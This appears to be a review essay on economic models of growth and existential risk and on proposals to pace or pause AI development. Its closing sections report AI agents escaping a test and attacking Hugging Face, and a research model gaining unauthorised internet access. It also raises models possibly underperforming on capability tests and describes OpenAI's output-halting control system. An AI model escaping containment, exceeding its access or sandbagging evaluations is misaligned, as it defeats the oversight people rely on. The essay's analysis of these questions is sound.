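The best-known version of the argument about wealth comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. In *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), researchers can work on ordinary technology, which makes people richer, or on technology that makes them safer. The argument goes like this:

1. Growth makes people richer and also gives them new ways to destroy themselves.
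2. While they are fairly poor, they want more consumption and spend little on safety, so the risk rises.
3. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.
4. They move resources into safety, and the risk falls.
5. Faster growth brings the fall sooner.

The yearly risk therefore follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling like pollution in many industrialising countries. Aschenbrenner calls the high-risk period a "time of perils", when people can already destroy civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to pay for much safety. The total risk is the area under the curve. Faster growth compresses the curve into fewer years, so the area shrinks even though the peak arrives earlier. But Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft allows that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy adds a lot of danger and research gets harder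 quickly.

In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the danger depends only on the level of technology. If it takes 50 years to pass through a dangerous stretch of technology, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, the total chance is about 9.5%. At twice the speed, it takes 25 years and the total chance is 4.9%. If progress stops halfway, the danger continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

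In general, if δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at technology level *A* and *s*(*A*) is the speed at which technology passes that level, the total risk is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*

and the chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*). Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster can't raise the total. If later technology never becomes safe enough, *X* is infinite and a temporary burst of speed makes no difference.

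To explain why later technology might be safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add to their model a planner who decides what share *x* of potential consumption people consume. People give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α · *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and β is greater than α. Better technology therefore adds danger if *x* stays the same, but a society that spent all its gains on safety would become safer.

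The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption too much to give up enough of it for safety. Most estimates of γ are above 1.

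Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. The hazard starts at 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This modest gain would disappear if the jump also raised the risk from AI by a little over one percentage point.

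The timing also makes the model awkward to apply to AI. Nobody in the simulation gives up anything for safety during the next 25 years, but many forecasters expect superintelligence long before then. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 draft, asked why the draft's graphs cover hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. A Singularitarian could answer that AI will also speed up growth, and that at 30% a year an economy would grow as much in about 20 months as it ordinarily does in 25 years. But that would leave a government very little time to notice that its citizens now care more about safety, pass laws and enforce them.

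The protection in this model is also very expensive. In the long run, the share of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, or about 70% per century, while the danger falls by only about a third per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. They add that anyone who opposes heavy regulation of AI, as the investor Marc Andreessen seems to, will need other reasons.

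They also assume the planner makes the best possible choices, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real governments fall far short of this. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis by Currie (2026), finds that teams racing to build powerful AI may invest less in safety than a planner would, though they eventually stop racing if it makes them rich enough.

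### When progress itself is the danger

So far the danger has come from living with a technology, which is a state risk. Launching a superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and so is a virus experiment that might go wrong. For these cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly danger rise with the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total by 2^(ζ−1):

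| ζ | Where the danger comes from | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Living with the technology | Half |
| 1 | Each new step, whenever people take it | The same |
| 2 | Each new step, and more so when steps come close together | Double |

If people spend the right amount on safety, faster progress can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1, because people respond to the extra danger by taking more care. But this result depends on one safety measure covering any number of experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. If all the danger comes from new steps, stopping progress completely is the safest choice.

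Real civilisations face both kinds of risk. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate could also be lower than the present one. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year, and the step risk is 1% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2). At *s* times today's speed, the total risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is proportional to 0.1/*s* + *s*. This is lowest when *s* = √0.1, or about a third of today's speed. If the state risk were 1% and the step risk 0.1%, the safest speed would be about three times today's.

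Some readers have taken the argument much further. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), from a business newsletter, concludes that danger "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, another newsletter piece, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But the danger of zero growth doesn't show that faster growth is safer than growth at the current rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result, like Ord's argument about progress, is about speeding up all technology together, not just AI.

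For AI, ζ is probably above 1. A company that trains its next model before anyone understands the last one can't use what people would have learned from it.

### How much risk growth is worth

People might accept some danger in return for growth even if growth doesn't make them safer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his basic model, AI makes everyone richer each year it runs, but each year also carries a fixed chance of extinction. People can switch it off permanently at any time and keep their gains. This is the case where ζ = 1, so the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk, but when people stop does.

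Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for a little longer brings a gain proportional to *g* and an expected loss proportional to δ*v*. People should therefore continue while *v* is less than *g*/δ. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption.

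Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and *v* starts at 6. People should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

A society that values every doubling of consumption equally would accept a one in three chance of extinction from AI to become 55 times richer. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, the society stops running the AI in less than five years. This is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that long-run survival needs a γ above 1, because people who care less and less about extra consumption are more willing to pay for safety and less willing to risk their lives for growth. For them, getting rich is a poor reason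 to run a dangerous AI, though being rich would still help them deal with the dangers they already face.

Jones makes an exception for longer lives. If AI cures diseases, its benefit and its potential harm are both measured in years of life, so the falling value of extra consumption matters much less. The economic case for taking risks therefore depends heavily on medicine, as Bostrom's does.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what risk a planner would accept if AI takes over the economy. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. In one scenario, the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5. If γ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short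 of certainty, because the benefits of endless growth are infinite.

The drop from 45% to 0.28% is startling, and most of it comes from a different assumption. Working back from their results, Growiec and Prettner set present consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth over 400 years of consumption, and people already have more than 99% of all the wellbeing that consumption can bring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead make a year of life worth about four years of consumption, to match estimates of what people will give up to reduce their risk of dying. Putting that value into Growiec and Prettner's scenario gives very different answers:

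| γ | Highest risk accepted, in Growiec and Prettner's results | If a year of life is worth four years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

The planner still accepts less risk as γ rises, but the accepted risk falls about sixfold from the top row to the bottom instead of 40,000-fold. These models therefore don't show that a sensible society would reject almost any risk. The right-hand column doesn't show that a 21% risk is acceptable either, because the scenario, like Bostrom's simplest model, leaves out the option of waiting.

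Growiec and Prettner's practical conclusion holds up better. Even with γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth four years of consumption, the figure is still about 75%. Even with sacrifices this large, people would regain their original level of consumption within about seven years at 30% growth.

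They also consider a risk that rises after the takeover because the AI ignores the side effects of growth, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose. No one is left in charge to spend the new wealth on protection. If this risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ at 1.5 would build the AI only if the link between the two were almost zero.

### Other dangers compared with AI

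A superintelligence could also reduce other risks to humanity. Growiec and Prettner agree that this would make building one a more attractive gamble, but they doubt it matters much. They think humanity could expect to survive a few hundred thousand years or more if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten or a hundred. An AI that nobody has made safe might shorten it to decades. They also point out that AI could add to the other risks, for instance by designing deadly viruses.

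*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk of delaying superintelligence with the risk of building it sooner. It uses Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which put the combined risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.3% per century, so each year of delay adds about 0.003 percentage points. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

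Future technologies are more worrying. Ord puts the risk this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and one in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying might reduce the total risk if these other dangers are greater than the danger from AI.

That comparison makes delay look worse than it is, because waiting one year adds only one year of the century's risk. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds about 0.08 percentage points, far less than the one point McAleese thinks a year of research removes. Even if the whole 8% fell within a single decade, a year's delay would add about 0.8 points, still slightly less than McAleese's one point.

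A better argument for speed concerns the order in which technologies arrive. If humanity has a 92% chance of surviving the other dangerous technologies and a 90% chance of surviving AI afterwards, its chance of surviving both is about 83% (0.92 × 0.90). If superintelligence comes first and removes the other dangers, the chance is 90%, about seven percentage points higher. But McAleese warns that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, and he estimates that losing seven years of research would cancel the gain.

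These figures are partly out of date. McAleese relied on forecasts that put human-level AI around 2040, and he expected alignment to take about 50 years. Many forecasters now expect AI to outdo human researchers within a year or two. If they are right, superintelligence will probably arrive before molecular nanotechnology and most of the other inventions on the list even if nobody speeds it up, so the argument about order gives much less reason to hurry.

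*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science when doing so might also help terrorists engineer viruses. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If there is no risk of ending civilisation, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers raise yearly deaths by less than about 0.15% of the population, or 12 million people today. The forecasts he uses are well below that level.

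The risk of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half forecasters with good track records, debated the risks. He estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the specialists' figures, faster science is not worth the risk if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the forecasters, and says that on their figures only someone who values the future extremely highly would object to faster science.

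A total utilitarian does value the future that highly. If the expected loss is the risk multiplied by the value of the future, a risk 140 times lower raises the threshold from 100 years to roughly 14,000, still far below the millions of years Bostrom has in mind. Clancy's case for faster science therefore works for people who care mostly about the next few generations, but on the impersonal view it could fail even with the more reassuring forecasts. His report also leaves out the risk from misaligned AI and predates the AI systems that METR studied in 2026.

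### Changing the order instead of the speed

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. McAleese recommends it because it would give alignment researchers more time without leaving people exposed to other new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for making viruses may improve safety more than changing the speed of all research.

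Suppose a method for making deadly viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 15, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between.

| What changes | Virus method arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Both come twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5% |
| Both take twice as long | Year 20 | Year 30 | 9.5% |
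| Only the defence speeds up | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0% |
| Only the virus method speeds up | Year 5 | Year 15 | 9.5% |

Speeding up both halves the risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument predicts, but speeding up only the defence removes it.

The usual objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will protect us. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He noted that military secrets last perhaps five years, and thought any division between useful and harmful subjects would break down within a decade. Research on how a virus infects cells, for example, may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

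It can even be unclear whether a change would raise or lower risk. McAleese thinks people genetically enhanced to be more intelligent might solve alignment sooner, but might also build dangerous AI sooner. Slowing AI research while chips keep improving could eventually let small, careless teams build a superintelligence on cheap hardware.

This is a serious objection to any detailed plan for all technology, but less so for particular cases. Monitoring waste water, for example, helps people find a virus without helping anyone design one. Clancy also replies that a separation of several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. In the table, the defence needs only a five-year advantage, which von Neumann thought secrecy could achieve.

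The last row of the table shows how faster progress can increase the danger. Clancy worries about a similar case, in which philanthropists speed up biology but the defence depends on advances in AI that their grants do not speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, and speeding up the dangerous technology reduces humanity's chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero.

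Whether speed makes us safer depends mostly on whether protection speeds up along with the danger. Cheaper computing and automated research might bring forward both a virus and its vaccine, but faster computers can't easily shorten the time needed for clinical trials, treaties and new laws. With superintelligence, the protection is alignment. Hurrying ends the other dangers sooner, with little loss of safety, if AI systems can do reliable alignment research as fast as they make each other more capable. But if people have to check that research themselves, at human speed, a faster race gives them fewer years to do it.

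## Whether development can be slowed, and at what cost

If people need years to check what AI systems are doing, somebody has to hold development back while they check. Yudkowsky's Principle of Nonsuppression ruled this out in 1999, on the grounds that bans backfire. Since then, people who want slower development have produced much more detailed proposals. Some advocate giving up whole fields of research, while others would limit the share of a company's computers that it may use for training.

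### Joy's relinquishment and Goertzel's AI Nanny

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for stopping. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use the technologies without large factories or rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

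Joy's main precedent was the decision to give up biological weapons. The United States ended its programme in 1969, partly because such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for others to copy, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. He wanted inspections on a much larger scale, and a code of ethics that would oblige scientists to refuse dangerous work and report it.

The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States could survive that programme because it had other ways to deter an attack, but it might not survive a rival that secretly built a superintelligence.

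Kurzweil replied to Joy in 2005 that people should give up only particular dangerous designs, such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and continue developing the rest of the field. That is sensible for nanotechnology but harder to apply to AI, because the same training can make a model better at both medicine and hacking.

Ben Goertzel's 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* suggests having an AI enforce the delay. The AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and command of a large force of robots. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from building technologies that threatened this work. It would avoid increasing its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything most people would oppose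 if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel thought the idea was worth examining but was not sure it was a good one.

The AI Nanny would remove most of the harm of delay, because people would no longer die of old age while they waited. But its designers would have to give a machine smarter than they are the right goals, make sure it kept them, and trust it with the world's police powers. That is most of the alignment problem, and they would have to solve it before the AI Nanny could give them more time to work on it.

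### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more conventional plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

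The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would cover training runs as large as those for two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24).

Governments could check compliance because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. They would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a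 hidden cluster of 16 could reach the lower limit, above which approval is required, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit, where the ban begins.

Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computation less effective. If they halved the computation needed every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^24 in seven years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This is a form of the relinquishment of knowledge that Joy proposed, and it is probably the weakest part of the plan, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

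Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. In 2025 they thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will did not exist. They also warned that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. AI has since begun to speed up its own development, so the limits would probably need to be tighter now.

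### Pacing instead of stopping

Many people in the industry now speak of "pacing" AI, which means controlling when companies reach each level of capability. In August 2026, soon after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for this, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the US government could begin without waiting for a treaty:

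- **A temporary pause.** Companies may not improve their most advanced models, including those they use internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** A company might have to spend 70% on customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use AI to develop AI only if the model doing the work finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
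- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company must stay below a maximum such as 1% a month.

The pause is the simplest option, but the Project regards it as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile training data and make their existing models cheaper to run. The minimum shares are more flexible, but they need auditors, who would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. The Project would therefore make companies publish the safety research. A company that used its safety share of computing power to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might avoid testing their best methods for fear of giving them away, so the Project would allow some secrets and start with a safety share of only 5%.

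Requiring companies to develop AI using only models at least nine months old would slow development most when AI is improving fastest, which is when the danger is greatest. People who doubt that AI can improve itself quickly should find the rule easy to accept, because if they are right it will change very little. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor. But nine months may be too short, because in Gan's model companies would have to use AI models 21 months old to delay development by a year.

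The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best option if the government ran it well, because a company could then earn the right to move faster by making its models safer. But the result would depend on the assessors, whom companies would press for low estimates and a hostile government might press for high ones. The suggested maximum is also very lax. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

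Dario Amodei of Anthropic came out in favour of pacing a month later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught developers little about dangerous AI. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

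Amodei changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own improvement and, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

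Amodei gives good reasons to think that research on current models is useful, but not for the figure of a year or two, since nobody has measured how much safety a year would add. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown negotiated by the leading companies might protect their position as well as the public. OpenAI has also said that no single company should decide the pace. Companies may not be able to arrange a slowdown alone, because some of the most useful agreements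 between them would, as Amodei notes, be legally difficult without government support.

### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, the usual argument for restrictions. Under this principle, a technology is held back until someone shows that it is safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, which he first set out in 2004, More argued that nobody can show this in advance, and that a society following the rule would have refused many of the inventions that now keep people alive. He wanted whoever proposes a restriction to bear the burden of proof, to count what people would lose through it, including benefits that never arrive, and to give known dangers priority over hypothetical ones. He also wanted any restriction to be in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

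More's advice is good for most technologies, and supporters of a pause should accept his point that delay means losing benefits. If a law delays a cure for cancer, people die whom the cure would have saved, even though no one can trace a particular death to the law. But More expects society to learn by trying things and correcting its mistakes. That works for a bad drug, which doctors can withdraw after it harms some patients, but if a machine killed everyone, no one would be left to correct the mistake.

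More's demand for proportion can also support strict limits. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than all the deaths in the world in a year. The disagreement is then about whether the risk really is 1%, and More could fairly ask for evidence. He had more reason to call the danger hypothetical in 2004 than anyone has had since the attack on Hugging Face, though it did little lasting damage.

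### Rivals who do not stop

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in 2025 that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

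How serious this is depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Catching up would presumably take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and stealing American methods, and they would have nothing new to copy. On these figures, the United States could manage the shorter end of Amodei's year or two by itself, but would need China's agreement for anything longer.

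Supporters of an AI race usually assume that the winner will be safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers that this assumption leaves out. The first is losing, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States.

A race to develop AI could also lead to war. Countries would rush to put AI into military systems, perhaps including those that control nuclear weapons. The balance of power would become harder to judge, because a government can't count a rival's AI abilities the way it counts missiles. Two countries might both expect to win a war, or one might attack because it feared falling permanently behind. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and remove a country's ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, since countermeasures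 might defeat even a superintelligence. But a government that feared losing this ability could still act rashly in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

The third danger is that both countries neglect safety to go faster and lose control of what they build, in which case it hardly matters who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

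Alibaba's plan is some evidence against that reading of China, although a company's plan doesn't establish government policy. The case for racing is still weakest where its supporters are most confident, which is about how powerful superintelligence would be. A superintelligence powerful enough to give one country control of the world could also be a disaster for that country if nobody can control it. A lead is valuable mainly because it gives the leader time to slow down and work on safety, and a leader who never slows down doesn't get that benefit.

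### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the AI race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma, as many people believe, depends on how bad each country thinks losing control of AI would be.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control of a superintelligence, both get −*C*. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and a pausing state that wins has none. But racing is faster, so between two equal states, with the lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

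The payoffs to one of two equal states, when *W* = 1, are then:

| What the states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both states would be better off if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 3, a state should pause if it trusts its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race. If *C* is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

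In general, let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both states do the same thing, *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control (here 0.85), and *B* the speed advantage of racing (here 1.5). A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *Wq*(1 − *e*^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sWq*(*e*^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

For two equal states and *W* = 1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser would still get some of the benefits, so that *W* = 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits therefore makes a moratorium easier to reach.

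If the states are unequal and the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the leader should pause once *C* reaches about 1, whatever its rival does. The follower has much less to lose from a gamble, so it should race against a pausing leader unless *C* is at least 3.7.

This is a useful correction to the claim that self-interest always leads to a race. But when both states in the model pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, slowly and with no risk. If pausing slowed development just as much but only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, *C* would have to be about 6 instead of 1.6 for two equal states to pause together. So this argument for a moratorium also depends on safety research working.

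Governments' beliefs about *C* matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the safety institutes that several countries set up, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and, according to Rendall and colleagues, has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this puts *W* close to 1 and *C* fairly low. If *W* is 1 and a government thinks defeat by its rival would be as bad as human extinction, its *C* is zero and no treaty will appeal to it.

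In the middle case, where *C* is 3, each government needs to know whether the other has paused. The chip inspections that Scher and colleagues propose would help them check. Inspections could let two governments that already fear losing control stop racing, but they couldn't create that fear in a government that lacks it.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, it might come too early, before researchers have the relevant systems to study, and use up the public's patience before the time when a pause would help most. Amodei objected to pausing in 2023 for this reason, but he says the models are worth studying in 2026. A government could also tie a pause to measured capabilities instead of a date, as the AI Futures Project suggests for adjusting the limits it proposes. But companies might then train their models to do badly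 on the tests.

A pause might also drive the work into secret or military projects. Yudkowsky feared this in 1999, when he expected that a small team could build a superintelligence. Secrecy is harder now, at least for private groups, because the work requires thousands of chips. Military projects are a more serious problem, because a law that binds only companies would not cover them. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Only an agreement that also binds governments, with inspectors each side trusts, would answer this objection.

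A pause can also leave a build-up of unused computing power, often called an overhang. If chips keep improving during the pause, developers can advance very quickly once it ends. In Gan's model, a company that pauses for a year at the start finishes only about five months late, because its computing power keeps doubling every six months. At that rate, computing power would increase about a millionfold during a ten-year halt.

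The overhang isn't always harmful. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the risk. But Gan assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly the next one follows. If it does, as seems likely for AI, the rush after a pause could make pausing worse than not pausing. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limits on training gradually when the pause ends, or by limiting chip production during the pause.

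Enforcement might become oppressive. A government that can find every large cluster of chips and question researchers about their work could use the same powers against other people. As algorithms improved, it would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more, since whoever controls very powerful AI could use it for surveillance and propaganda. That comparison is fair for a short halt, during which inspectors would mostly visit data centres, but it is much less reassuring for a halt of several decades. Goertzel's AI Nanny would need worldwide surveillance from the start.

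Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to prepare for it. On the impersonal view, a permanent ban could be nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, and a permanent ban would be worth nothing. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 17%.

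An expiry date on the ban would help, because supporters would have to win the argument again each time it expired. But a deadline would also tempt companies to wait it out instead of working on safety. Pauses so far have all been very short.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI began slowing down in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system that added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down. Neither company was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

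At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. OpenAI then went further on its own and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains the safeguards it now uses.

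OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the pause. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails.

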